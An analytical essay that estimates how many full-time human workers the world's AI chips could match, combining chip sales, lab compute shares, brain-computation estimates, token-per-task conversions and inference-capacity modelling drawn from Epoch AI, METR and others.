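An Nvidia GB200, the version of the B200 that most data centres use, provides about 2.5 H100e and needs about 2.1 kilowatts of power, including its share of the server and other computing equipment. At that efficiency, the 4.5 million H100e sold in the last quarter of 2025 needed nearly 4 gigawatts, not counting cooling. That is twice the capacity OpenAI had built in its whole history. Morales also mentions 93 large "AI factories" with a total projected capacity of around 50 gigawatts, which could run about 60 million H100e at the same efficiency if all the power went to computing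 equipment.

A shortage of packaging or memory limits how many chips the factories make, while a shortage of power leaves finished chips waiting to be installed, and both can happen at once. If power is now the tighter limit, installation delays will grow, and sales figures will exceed the number of chips in use by more than they did in 2025. But Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, still describes demand for chips as outstripping supply.

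How long the growth can continue may depend on money. In May 2026 Epoch AI expected capital spending on AI to approach a rate of $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of the world's economic output. In June it found that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026, according to its *AI data centers*. After that, the companies would have to borrow, raise money from investors or spend their savings.

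AI chips provide about 30% more computing power per dollar each year. For the computing power sold each quarter to keep growing 2.5-fold a year, spending would have to grow about 1.9-fold a year (2.5 ÷ 1.3), from $1 trillion to $3.7 trillion in two years. The large cloud companies have been raising their spending by about 70% a year, enough for 2.2-fold growth in computing power. This estimate is rough, because new installed compute grew 2.7-fold in 2025 with a similar rise in spending. Still, the trend seems unlikely to last until 2030 unless AI makes the economy grow much faster.

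### The five largest AI developers

The companies that own AI chips are often not the ones that use them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the chips they use from cloud companies. Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute, but about half of that goes to its cloud business, and some of the rest runs services such as recommendations.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much five leading developers were using for research, training and inference in December 2025:

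| Developer | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The OpenAI figure has the best support, because the company disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts that capacity to H100e by assuming that OpenAI's chips reflect the mix Nvidia was selling in each year, which gives about 900 H100e per megawatt. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion gives 1.64 million H100e, very close to the estimate from capacity.

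The main doubt about the conversion is whether the 1.9 gigawatts include cooling and other overheads. If they do, which Epoch AI gives a 10% chance, OpenAI had just over 1 million H100e. The first section's estimate of OpenAI's digital workers used a similar figure, 1.1 million. Using 1.74 million instead would raise the estimate by more than half.

The main evidence for Anthropic's capacity is a memo that its competitor OpenAI wrote for investors, which put it at 1.4 gigawatts. That is about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity, but Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud computing in 2025. Anthropic may have added most of its chips late in the year, or paid less for Amazon's and Google's chips than OpenAI paid for Nvidia's. Amazon's data-centre campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, held the equivalent of about 470,000 Nvidia H100s, which also supports a large total.

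The figures for Google DeepMind and Meta depend on how their parent companies divide their chips. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100e, but outside analysts thought roughly half of its compute in mid-2025 went to recommendation systems, such as the one that selects posts for an Instagram feed.

The five medians add up to 6.1 million H100e. That is 38% of the 16 million H100e that were running if installation takes one quarter, or 51% of the 12 million that were running if it takes two. Epoch AI's conclusion in May 2026 that these labs probably used less than half of the world's compute is therefore likely but not certain.

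Nobody has published a full breakdown of the rest. Likely users include smaller developers of language models, companies running open models such as DeepSeek's, and systems for recommendations, images, video, biology and robotics.

The labs' share has probably grown since then. OpenAI's compute quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, growing faster than the world total. Anthropic paid almost $10 billion for compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, compared with a reported $6.8 billion for cloud computing in all of 2025. It has also agreed to rent SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100e, roughly half of what SpaceXAI used in December.

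OpenAI and Anthropic cannot keep growing faster than the world's total compute for long. If together they start with 20% of the total and their share grows by a third each year, they reach 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five. After that, their compute can grow only about as fast as chip factories expand the total.

### How much could replace human work

Only chips used for inference count toward deployment. According to Epoch AI, inference used about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, and research and development, which includes training, used the other half. The share for research and development was larger in 2024, when most of it went to experiments rather than the final training of models.

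If all five labs had the same split as OpenAI, their inference in December 2025 used about 3 million H100e. Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, on chips that are probably missing from OpenAI's total. These chips may add as much as 0.4 million H100e.

- With 16 million H100e running: 3.0 to 3.4 million ÷ 16 million ≈ 19% to 21%
- With 12 million H100e running: 3.0 to 3.4 million ÷ 12 million ≈ 25% to 28%

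About a fifth to a quarter of the world's working AI compute was running the leading labs' models for users. The weakest assumption is that the labs split their compute evenly between serving users and research and training. Most of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 went to research and training, and the splits at the other three labs are unknown. But the calculation leaves out smaller developers and open models. It also counts many conversations that replace nobody's work, since OpenAI alone has around a billion users.

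Owners could also move chips to inference from other uses. A GPU that ranks Instagram posts can run a language model, although older chips with little memory would do it badly. If the five labs had stopped all research and training, they would have had 6.1 million H100e for inference, twice as much as before. If every owner had switched to inference, the total would have been 12 to 16 million H100e, four to five times the original amount. But Meta would have lost the advertising revenue that helps pay for its chips, and the labs would have stopped developing their next models.

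Applying the same shares to September 2026 gives about 7 million H100e used for inference at the leading labs, out of the 26 to 33 million running. The true figure is probably higher if OpenAI and Anthropic have kept growing faster than the rest of the industry and haven't put most of their new chips into research.

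## Dividing the chip stock by the brain estimate

The simplest version of the calculation takes all the chips that Epoch AI estimates companies had sold by the end of 2025 and divides their computing power by Carlsmith's central figure for the brain:

- 20 million H100e × 2×10^15 FLOP/s = 4×10^22 FLOP/s
- 4×10^22 FLOP/s ÷ 10^15 FLOP/s per brain = 40 million brain equivalents

That is roughly the population of Canada. But Carlsmith's estimate based on counting spikes at synapses ranges from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. The same chips match 4 billion brains, about half of humanity, at the low end of that range, and 400,000, the population of a medium-sized city, at the high end.

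All three results assume that every chip is installed, runs at its peak speed and does nothing but inference.

### From brain equivalents to full-time workers

The count is more realistic if we assume that half of the chips do inference, as at OpenAI in 2025, and that they reach 15% of their peak speed, near the middle of Epoch AI's range. Machines can also run all 168 hours of the week instead of a 40-hour work week, which multiplies the count by 4.2.

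- 4×10^22 FLOP/s × 50% × 15% = 3×10^21 FLOP/s
- 3×10^21 ÷ 10^15 = 3 million minds running at once
- 3 million × 168 ÷ 40 ≈ 12.6 million full-time workers

The world had 8.1 billion people in 2024, according to *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*. If somewhat fewer than half of them have jobs, the human workforce is about 3.5 billion. At 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, the chips add the equivalent of one worker for every 280 employed people. At 10^13 they add 1.3 billion workers, more than a third of the human workforce, and at 10^17 they add 126,000.

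The half share is generous, since it applies OpenAI's split to chips that rank Instagram posts or train other companies' models. The 15% is also a guess here, because it describes language models and nobody knows what utilisation a program that worked like a brain would reach.

For September 2026, the middle of the extrapolated range for running chips is about 30 million H100e:

- 30 million H100e × 2×10^15 FLOP/s = 6×10^22 FLOP/s
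- 6×10^22 × 50% × 15% = 4.5×10^21 FLOP/s
- 4.5×10^21 ÷ 10^15 × 4.2 ≈ 19 million full-time workers

This is one for every 185 people at work. The 12.6 million above included chips still waiting for installation, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Counting only the 12 to 16 million H100e running at the end of 2025 gives 8 to 10 million workers, so the number roughly doubled in nine months.

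### Which input matters most

The table below changes one input at a time and leaves the others at the values in the September 2026 calculation.

| Input | Range | Full-time workers | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips running | 26–42 million H100e | 16–26 million | 1.6 |
| Share used for inference | 20%–100% | 8–38 million | 5 |
| Utilisation | 5%–30% | 6–38 million | 6 |
| Hours that count as one worker's week | 168–40 | 4.5–19 million | 4.2 |
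| Computation per brain | 10^17–10^13 FLOP/s | 190,000–1.9 billion | 10,000 |

The upper figure for chips counts every chip sold as running. The lower figure for inference is roughly the share of the world's compute that the leading labs used to serve their models.

Moving the brain estimate from its least to its most favourable value changes the answer 10,000-fold. Doing the same with all the other inputs together changes it about 200-fold, so better data on chip sales would hardly narrow the range of answers.

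The range in the table may be too narrow, since Carlsmith didn't rule out a requirement above 10^21 FLOP/s. At 10^21 FLOP/s, all the world's inference chips together could run four or five minds.

An average over such a wide range can mislead. If 10^13, 10^15 and 10^17 were equally likely, the average number of workers would be about 640 million, but nearly all of that would come from the most favourable case, 10^13. The other two cases each give 19 million or fewer.

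Chip ratings can introduce a smaller error. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* bases the H100e on "dense" operations, which gives the H100 about 2×10^15 per second. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* lists the same chip at 4×10^15, the rating Nvidia advertises for "sparse" arithmetic, in which the chip skips some of the zeros in a model. Multiplying Epoch AI's chip count by the sparse rating would wrongly double the estimated number of workers.

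### Starting from electricity

*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* estimates the world's AI compute without using chip sales. It adapts the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev's ranking of civilisations by the power they command, so it starts from energy. Data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, an average of 47 gigawatts. The paper divides this by 1.3 to remove cooling and other overheads, assumes that AI used 5% to 30% of the rest, and assumes 10^12 FLOP for each joule:

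- 47 gigawatts ÷ 1.3 × 5% to 30% ≈ 1.8 to 11 gigawatts
- 1.8 to 11 gigawatts × 10^12 FLOP per joule ≈ 1.8×10^21 to 1.1×10^22 FLOP/s

At the paper's central figure of 10^16 FLOP/s per brain, the chip stock equals 180,000 to 1.1 million brain equivalents. For brain estimates from 10^15 to 10^17 FLOP/s, the paper gives a range of 10^5 to 10^7 brain equivalents, although its inputs give a low end of 18,000. It puts the joint uncertainty at 1.5 to 2 orders of magnitude in each direction, or a factor of about 30 to 100.

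Chip sales imply a similar amount of compute. Companies had sold about 7 million H100e by the end of 2024, which at 15% utilisation would deliver 2.1×10^21 FLOP/s, near the bottom of the paper's range. The agreement gives both estimates some support because electricity use and chip revenue are separate kinds of evidence, but the range is wide enough that a rough match was likely.

The paper's efficiency figure of 10^12 FLOP per joule also looks too high. An Nvidia GB200 peaks at about 2.4×10^12, so it would need 42% utilisation to average 10^12. At 15% utilisation it delivers about 3.6×10^11, which would lower the paper's range by almost two thirds and put the estimate from chip sales close to the middle of it.

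Chips are also much less energy-efficient than brains. On the paper's figures, one brain equivalent draws 10 kilowatts, 500 times as much as a brain. Running one for each of the 8.1 billion people alive would take about four times the energy humanity now uses, including fuel for cars and heating.

In one of the paper's scenarios for 2035, chips become a hundred times more efficient, and one brain equivalent per person uses only 5% of the world's energy. Epoch AI finds that leading chips have become roughly 40% more energy-efficient each year. At that pace, a hundredfold improvement takes about 14 years, so chips would reach that efficiency around 2040 rather than 2035.

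### Counting minds instead of workers

*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, uses the same division to count only AI systems with traits that might lead people to take them seriously as minds, such as lasting goals, a stable personality and the ability to learn. An AI companion could qualify, but a program that translates contracts probably would not.

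One of the paper's two methods is to forecast the world's total AI compute, assume that digital minds use between 0.001% and 10% of it, and divide that share by the computation one mind needs. The percentages are low partly because they also account for idle chips and poor utilisation. The most plausible range, according to the paper, is 0.001% to 0.1%.

For the computation per mind, the paper offers several benchmarks. One is Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s. Another is 10^14, on the grounds that much of the brain controls movement and the body rather than thought. A third is a language model that processes 100 tokens a second. For Llama-2 7B, a small model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, this takes 1.4×10^12 FLOP/s. (The paper's figure for the much larger Llama-3 405B, 8×10^14, seems to be ten times too high, because 2 × 405 billion × 100 is about 8×10^13.)

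The choice of benchmark changes the estimated number of digital minds about 700-fold. In the paper's moderate scenario, the world has 6.2×10^23 FLOP/s in 2030. If digital minds use 0.01% of that, it could run 62,000 of them by the whole-brain benchmark or 44 million by the Llama-2 benchmark.

The paper still concludes that compute is unlikely to be a hard limit. Its other method, which estimates demand for each kind of product, gives a median of 4.8 million digital minds in 2030. The mean is much higher, at 265 million, because a few unlikely scenarios contain very large numbers. Even at 10^15 FLOP/s each, 4.8 million minds would need less than 1% of the forecast compute.

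That conclusion is reasonable for companions and personal assistants, which make up most of the median, but not for replacing the human workforce. Matching 3.5 billion full-time workers at 10^15 FLOP/s would take 8.3×10^23 FLOP/s, more than the whole chip stock in the moderate scenario could provide even if every chip ran at its peak.

The paper's compute forecasts already look low. In the most conservative of its five scenarios, chip production never grows and total compute reaches 7.8×10^22 FLOP/s in 2030. The 42 million H100e sold by September 2026 already provide 8.4×10^22 FLOP/s. If the stock keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, it will pass the moderate scenario's 2030 level in late 2028.

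### Growth is easier to estimate than the level

The brain estimate doesn't affect how fast the number of brain equivalents grows. If the chip stock triples, the number triples, whether a brain needs 10^13 FLOP/s or 10^17.

Fast growth also makes an error in the brain estimate less important for some purposes. At 2.5-fold growth a year, the stock takes about two and a half years to grow tenfold. Starting from September 2026 and keeping the half share and 15% utilisation, the chips would match 3.5 billion full-time workers on these dates:

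- mid-2027 at 10^13 FLOP/s per brain
- mid-2032 at 10^15
- mid-2037 at 10^17

At this growth rate, brain estimates that differ 10,000-fold give dates ten years apart. But spending on chips is unlikely to support such growth for so long. If the stock doubled only every two years, each factor of ten would take 6.6 years, and the three dates would span 27 years.

### Separate minds would need far more memory

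The division also assumes that arithmetic is the scarce resource. If every AI worker needed its own memory, as every brain does, the count would be much lower. At one byte per synapse, a brain model fills the memory of 1,250 H100s, so the 30 million H100e running in September 2026 could hold about 24,000 separate brain models. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* assumes ten times as much memory per brain, which reduces the count to about 2,400. This limit doesn't apply to copies of today's models that share one set of weights.

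### A brain equivalent is not a job

Even if the brain estimate were exact, the number of brain equivalents could not be used to work out how many jobs the chips could do. Many of the 3.5 billion human workers farm, build, cook or care for people, and chips cannot do that work without robots. For office work, a model may need far less computation than a brain uses, or it may need more.

Suppose a person takes half an hour to write a 500-word page. At 10^15 FLOP/s, the brain does the equivalent of 1.8×10^18 FLOP in that time. A model of GPT-5's assumed size can write a page that long with 2×10^14 FLOP, about 9,000 times less. Dividing the chip stock by the brain estimate would therefore greatly understate how many human writers the chips could match in output.

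Other tasks narrow the gap or reverse it. An agent looking for a bug in a large program may read the same files many times, test several fixes and discard most of them. If it processed 6 million tokens on a job that takes a programmer half an hour, it would use about as much computation as the programmer's brain. At 60 million tokens, it would use ten times as much.

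## Counting AI workers by tokens and tasks

When an AI agent fixes a bug, its developer can count the tokens it used. If a programmer would have taken an hour to fix the same bug, those tokens count as an hour of work. Researchers can use this comparison to count AI workers without knowing how much computation a brain does. They divide the number of tokens the chips produce in a day by the number needed to do one person's daily work.

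Epoch AI used this method in October 2025 to reach its figure of 7 million digital workers at OpenAI. Most of the uncertainty comes from the last step, which converts tokens into an equivalent number of people.

### OpenAI's tokens per day

The calculation starts from OpenAI's 480,000 H100e for inference, which deliver about 1.2×10^20 FLOP/s at 12% utilisation. Epoch AI put the 90% interval for the company's whole stock at 800,000 to 1.4 million H100e. It assumed that newer chips ran GPT-5 at 4 bits and older ones at 8, and took its utilisation range partly from estimates for two open models, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-R1. In round numbers:

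- 1.2×10^20 FLOP/s × 86,400 seconds ≈ 10^25 FLOP a day
- 10^25 ÷ 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token ≈ 17 to 100 trillion tokens a day

A second estimate ignores the chips and starts from how much people used ChatGPT. Users sent 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, 5.8 times as many as a year earlier, which implies about 4 billion a day by September. At 4,000 tokens each, that makes 16 trillion tokens. Adding a quarter for the API, the service through which other companies' software uses the models, gives 20 trillion. (A reply of 4,000 tokens would be about 3,000 words, so the figure presumably includes reasoning that users never see.)

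Epoch AI combined the two estimates and got a median of 19 trillion tokens a day. The chip estimate measures what OpenAI could have produced and the message estimate measures what its customers used, so the two should agree only if the chips were fairly busy. Epoch AI checked the result against a figure for Google, whose models reportedly processed 980 trillion tokens in July 2025. That is about 32 trillion a day, although Epoch AI gives 35 trillion. The comparison is loose because "processed" normally includes both the input a model receives and the text it generates.

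### What one working day is worth in tokens

One way to convert tokens into workers is to treat thinking as silent speech. Epoch AI assumed a thinking speed of 380 words, or about 500 tokens, a minute. That is 240,000 tokens over eight hours. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers.

That assumes a token from GPT-5 is worth as much as a token of human thought. The alternative is to count the tokens a model uses to complete a task. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own, times people on software tasks and then gives the same tasks to models. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. At that rate, eight hours of work takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens, which gives 2.4 to 24 million workers.

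Comparing the two conversions shows that GPT-5 used between 3 and 33 tokens for every token of human thought. The ratio can also reverse, as in translation, where Epoch AI points out that GPT-5 uses far fewer tokens than a human translator's thinking time would suggest. Epoch AI therefore combined both conversions and got a median of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval of 400,000 to around 300 million.

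The median is near the middle of the METR-based range and far below 80 million, so the result depends mainly on how GPT-5 did on software tasks.

### Why the brain method gives a smaller number

On the same chips, the brain method gives only about 100,000 workers. Epoch AI's article calls this "around 500×" smaller than its own estimate of 7 million, but the ratio is only 70, or 60 without rounding.

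The 500 probably comes from an earlier draft. The article's one-line summary still says that Epoch AI found enough compute for "tens of millions" of digital workers, and 500 times 100,000 is 50 million.

The difference in working hours explains a factor of three in the real gap. To see where the rest comes from, it helps to turn each token figure back into computing power. Producing 19 trillion tokens with 10^25 FLOP takes about 5.3×10^11 FLOP per token, so each conversion implies a speed for one worker during an eight-hour day:

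| Conversion | Tokens per working day | Workers at OpenAI | Implied FLOP/s per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking speed | 240,000 | 80 million | 4×10^12 |
| METR tasks, low token use | 800,000 | 24 million | 1.5×10^13 |
| Combined median | 2.7 million | 7 million | 5×10^13 |
| METR tasks, high token use | 8 million | 2.4 million | 1.5×10^14 |
| Carlsmith's brain estimate | 55 million | 350,000 | 10^15 |

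The combined median implies 5×10^13 FLOP/s. This is one-twentieth of Carlsmith's central figure, but it is within the range of 10^13 to 10^17 that he got from counting spikes at synapses, so the two methods are consistent.

The brain and token methods also measure different things. Carlsmith asked how much computation would be enough for everything a brain can do. A brain runs all its circuits, including those for balance and recognising faces, whatever its owner is doing. Epoch AI asked how much computation one model uses for jobs it can already finish, so the average excluded jobs that GPT-5 could not do. If later models take on harder work by reasoning for longer, tokens per working day could rise towards the 55 million in the last row, and the token method would then give as few workers as the brain method.

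### From OpenAI to the world

Epoch AI estimated only OpenAI's workforce. A rough extension to the rest of the world, which is not Epoch AI's own, multiplies the result by the ratio of the chip stocks at the end of September 2025:

- 16 million H100e worldwide ÷ 1.1 million H100e at OpenAI ≈ 14.5
- 14.5 × 7 million ≈ 100 million digital workers

This is one AI worker for every 35 of the world's 3.5 billion employed people. Scaling the 90% interval the same way gives 6 million to 4.4 billion AI workers. The brain method gives about 1.5 million minds on the same chips, or one for every 2,400 employed people.

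The figure of 100 million is probably too high for 2025. It includes chips that companies had bought but not installed, and without them it falls to about 75 million. It also applies OpenAI's 44% inference share to all the world's AI compute, although most of that compute probably went to users other than the leading labs.

*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?*, a personal blog post from March 2026, estimates only 6.8 million AI workers worldwide. Its worker writes 100 tokens a second for 160 hours a month, or 2.9 million tokens per eight-hour day, which is almost the same as Epoch AI's combined median. The two sources differ on supply. At that rate, 6.8 million workers would average 13 trillion tokens a day, less than Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI alone half a year earlier. One of the blog's methods uses about $90 billion in yearly revenue to estimate how many workers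 customers were paying for, so it reflects the size of the market more than the capacity of the chips.

OpenAI's 7 million digital workers alone would be more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer, which has 2.1 million. That is still only one for every 500 people at work, which Epoch AI considers too few to make the economy grow explosively, even if the AIs could do any job. But a fraction of them could outnumber the humans doing AI research, since the leading AI labs together employ roughly 10,000 people.

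### Estimates that start from training runs

A developer that has just trained a model owns enough chips to run many copies of it. Several earlier estimates relied on this fact instead of counting chips. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated that training GPT-4 took about 3×10^25 FLOP over 115 days, or 3×10^18 FLOP/s. At 10^12 FLOP per token, the same chips could generate 3 million tokens a second. Davidson assumed each copy would generate ten tokens a second, so the chips could run 300,000 copies of GPT-4. He expected that number to grow tenfold with each new generation.

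Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, suggested in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the first human-level systems might amount to "perhaps 100 million human-equivalents". He assumed that better models would cost no more per token than earlier ones. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a person.

The same method can be applied to 2030, when an extrapolation with Epoch AI's model puts the largest training run at about 1.9×10^29 FLOP. Completing that run in 100 days would take 2.2×10^22 FLOP/s. At 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, the developer could use the same computing power to run 22 million human-level AIs.

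The same chips could run about 6 billion AI workers if we count by tokens instead of brain estimates. In 2024, ChatGPT was writing perhaps 9 million tokens a second, enough for 675,000 people at 13 tokens a second each. The 2030 training run would be 9,000 times the size of GPT-4's, and multiplying 675,000 by 9,000 gives about 6 billion. This assumes that a model able to do any professional's job needs no more compute per token than GPT-4 did, and no more tokens for the work than a person needs words. If a working day takes the 0.8 to 8 million tokens that GPT-5 needed on METR's tasks, the number of workers falls to between 300 million and 3 billion.

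The choice of human speed matters less but is still arbitrary. People type at about 1.2 tokens a second and read at about 5. Aschenbrenner used 1.7 for a person's inner monologue, and Epoch AI's estimate of human thinking speed is about 8. Typing speed, the slowest of these benchmarks, gives eleven times as many workers as Davidson's benchmark.

Counting only the chips from one training run may also undercount AI workers. A company whose AI could do any remote job could turn rented chips directly into revenue, so it could outbid almost every other cloud customer. The limit would then be the world's stock of chips, unless the company or its government kept the model off rented chips for security.

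### Pricing work in chip-hours

Milkweed's *Compute as People* estimates AI labor from prices, without counting tokens. On METR's software tasks, AI did 13 human hours of work for about $80 at API prices, or roughly $6 an hour. Renting an H100 from Amazon cost about twice that per hour, so half an hour on an H100 was equivalent to an hour of expert work. At the end of 2024, 4 million H100e could therefore do 8 million hours of work every hour. Milkweed concluded that even an AI able to do every white-collar task would add only about 1% to a workforce of a billion knowledge workers.

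At 40 hours a week, the 8 million are equivalent to 34 million full-time workers, or 3.4%. The chip count was also too low. It included only Nvidia chips and assumed that Nvidia had 90% of the market. Epoch AI's later data put the world total at about 7 million H100e. With both corrections, the estimate rises to nearly 60 million full-time workers, or 6%.

*Compute as People* also forecasts that if the cost of inference fell at least tenfold a year, the chips could do the work of 1% of knowledge workers in 2025, 10% in 2026 and 100% in 2027.

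The assumption about cost has held up. In September 2026 Epoch AI found that the price of a fixed level of AI performance was falling 13-fold a year. But customers tend to move to newer, more expensive models once these can do more, so a better test of the forecast is how many copies of the best current models the chips can run.

Li and Bye's estimate from October 2026 makes that test possible. They projected how much high-bandwidth memory factories would ship from 2025 through 2027, worked out how many Nvidia GB300 chips it could supply, and multiplied by the number of agent sessions each chip can run at once. The result of 140 to 700 million full-time workers covers all three years. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the chips sold in those years will add up to about 130 million H100e. The 30 million running in September 2026 were a little under a quarter of that:

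- 30 ÷ 130 × 140 to 700 million ≈ 32 to 160 million full-time workers
- 32 to 160 million ÷ 1 billion knowledge workers ≈ 3% to 16%

The forecast of 10% for 2026 assumes that every chip does inference, and on that assumption it falls inside this range. Newer chips run agents better than their H100e rating suggests, so the true share was probably in the lower part of the range. For 2027, the same estimate gives 14% to 70% with the most capable models. With the cheaper model that Li and Bye also considered, the hardware could match the hours of eight times the number of knowledge workers, but that model can do less of their work.

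Having enough chips for 10% of knowledge work did not mean that AI did 10% of it. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* summarises an August 2026 survey of 1,106 employed Americans, in which one in five said that AI now did work they had once handed to a coworker or contractor. Someone who hands over one task a month counts the same in that survey as someone who hands over half a job. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a more demanding test from November 2026, in which its researchers gave Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models real tasks from their own organisation. None of the six met the standard for an employee.

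### Clean tasks, failed attempts and supervision

The METR-based conversion relies on tasks that suit AI unusually well. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that its tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and that they are "cleaner" than ordinary jobs, which involve other people and have no automatic score. The human times are also for people new to the project. An employee who has worked on a program for years might fix in ten minutes what takes a new contractor an hour, so an agent that matches the contractor would do only ten minutes of the employee's work.

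Failed attempts also use tokens. METR's headline measure is the length of task that a model completes half the time. If a model succeeds in half its attempts and somebody can tell which half, each success uses the tokens of two attempts, and the count falls from 7 million workers to 3.5 million. Milkweed's evidence has the same weakness, because the finding that models usually cost less than a tenth of a software engineer's pay covers only successful runs.

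Errors matter more in longer jobs. Epoch AI multiplied the tokens for a one-hour task by eight to estimate a working day. But if a day's work consists of eight linked steps, each with an even chance of success, the whole job succeeds on average only once in 256 attempts unless something catches the mistakes. According to METR (2026), an agent's results on most current tasks improve quickly with initial spending but level off sooner than a person's. An agent that looks very cheap on a one-hour task may therefore be expensive on a week-long one, or fail at it altogether.

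Longer jobs are now common. OpenAI reports that by May 2026, 80.6% of a sample of individual users of Codex, its coding agent, had made at least one request that would take a person more than half an hour. Longer jobs have not necessarily made AI less competitive. By one estimate, the best models finish tasks at the limit of their reliability for about 3% of what a person would cost, and that share has not risen as the tasks have grown longer.

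People also have to give the agents work and check the results. The investor Tunguz, writing about OpenAI's published figures, reports that its research staff logged 3.14 agent-workdays for every eight-hour human shift in mid-August 2026, and that a typical researcher ran four agents at once. At 3.14 agent-workdays per shift, 7 million digital workers would need about 2.2 million human supervisors. The number may be higher in practice because OpenAI's researchers are probably better than most people at managing agents, or lower if better agents need less attention.

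### Rereading and long contexts

The most common mistake in using recent token counts is to treat all tokens as new work. Before each step, an agent rereads its instructions, the files it has opened and everything it has done so far. Downing (2026) reports in *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* that agents used 7.3 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, while people used 1.4 trillion. Most of the agents' tokens were text they had already read.

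The KV cache lets chips skip most of the repeated arithmetic. In *AgentX*, a test of chips on long coding sessions, more than 95% of the text an agent needed was already in the cache (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026).

The choice of which tokens to count can change the total for a working day by more than a factor of ten. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from METR, agents read about 29 million tokens and wrote 500,000 in each eight-hour run, as Milkweed notes. Counting everything gives about 29.5 million tokens per day, well above Epoch AI's range of 0.8 to 8 million, while the output alone falls below that range. If the cache had held 95% of the input, the agent would have processed about 2 million new tokens of input and output, close to the 2.7 million behind Epoch AI's median.

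Cached text still takes up memory and bandwidth. Epoch AI acknowledged in 2025 that long contexts would lower utilisation and that counting the labs' memory bandwidth might work better. The newer estimate suggests that this matters a great deal. In the 2025 calculation, each H100e used for inference did the work of about 20 full-time employees, if weekend operation is included. Li and Bye's totals, divided by the 130 million H100e, come to between 1 and 5 employees each. Bigger models and longer contexts probably each explain some of the difference, but nobody has published a breakdown.

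### Tokens per task in 2026

Measurements from 2026 do not show a steady rise in tokens per task. Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking firm, gave leading models the same set of test problems in September. At its highest effort setting, GPT-6 Astra wrote 27,000 tokens per task, while Claude Fable 5.1 wrote 78,000 and got the same score. If we divided the same daily output of tokens by these numbers, we would count almost three times as many workers for Astra as for Fable.

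That would be misleading if Astra's tokens took more computation to produce. Astra used fewer tokens than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but cost about 60% more because each token was more expensive. Prices include profit, so they are only a rough guide to computation. Even so, counting workers by tokens requires a new conversion rate for every model.

Figures for whole working days are rarer. SemiAnalysis published examples of its analysts using Claude Opus 4.7 to build financial models, study company earnings and turn spreadsheets into dashboards. These examples suggest that eight hours of such work uses roughly 7 to 30 million tokens and costs $7 to $30. Most of those tokens were probably cached, so only 0.35 to 1.5 million may have been new, which is no more than Epoch AI assumed for GPT-5.

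Harder work seems to need more tokens. METR's results suggest that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model from late 2025, needed a budget of tens of millions of tokens to manage tasks that take people a few hours, though it may not have used the whole budget. The most expensive case is OpenAI's own researchers, whose median spending on inference rose from $14 a day in late March 2026 to more than $600 by mid-August, according to Tunguz. Dividing that by 3.14 agent-workdays gives about $190 per day of agent work, compared with the $8 to $80 implied by Epoch AI's 2025 figures.

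## How many tokens the chips can serve, and how many are wanted

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated how many tokens the world's newest chips could generate each second, using a model of how chips process a request. The estimate was far higher than the number people were using, but use was growing about tenfold a year and capacity only 3.4-fold.

The model assumes that all the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 run Kimi K2.6. These Nvidia Blackwell chips, 1.9 million GB200s and 1.5 million GB300s, made up roughly 40% of the world's AI compute. Kimi K2.6 has a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token.

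### Inside one rack

Reading a prompt and writing an answer both involve arithmetic and moving data. The chips can calculate and move data at the same time, so reading and writing each take about as long as the slower of those two tasks.

Epoch AI's standard request has 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. Suppose a rack of 72 GB200s handles B of these requests at once.

To process one prompt of 8,000 tokens, the rack does 2 × 32 billion FLOP per token, or 5.1×10^14 FLOP in total. At its 4-bit peak of 7.2×10^17 FLOP/s, that takes 0.7 milliseconds. Attention, the step that relates each token to the text before it, brings the total to about 1 millisecond per request. Moving the data is quick because the rack reads the model's 500 gigabytes of weights only once for the whole batch.

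To write a response, the rack has to read the weights again for every output token. At 576 terabytes per second, reading them 1,000 times takes 868 milliseconds. The rack also reads each user's cache 1,000 times, which adds about half a millisecond per request.

| Stage | Arithmetic (milliseconds) | Moving data (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Reading 8,000 tokens | 1 × B | 0.9 + 0.0005 × B |
| Writing 1,000 tokens | 0.5 × B | 868 + 0.5 × B |

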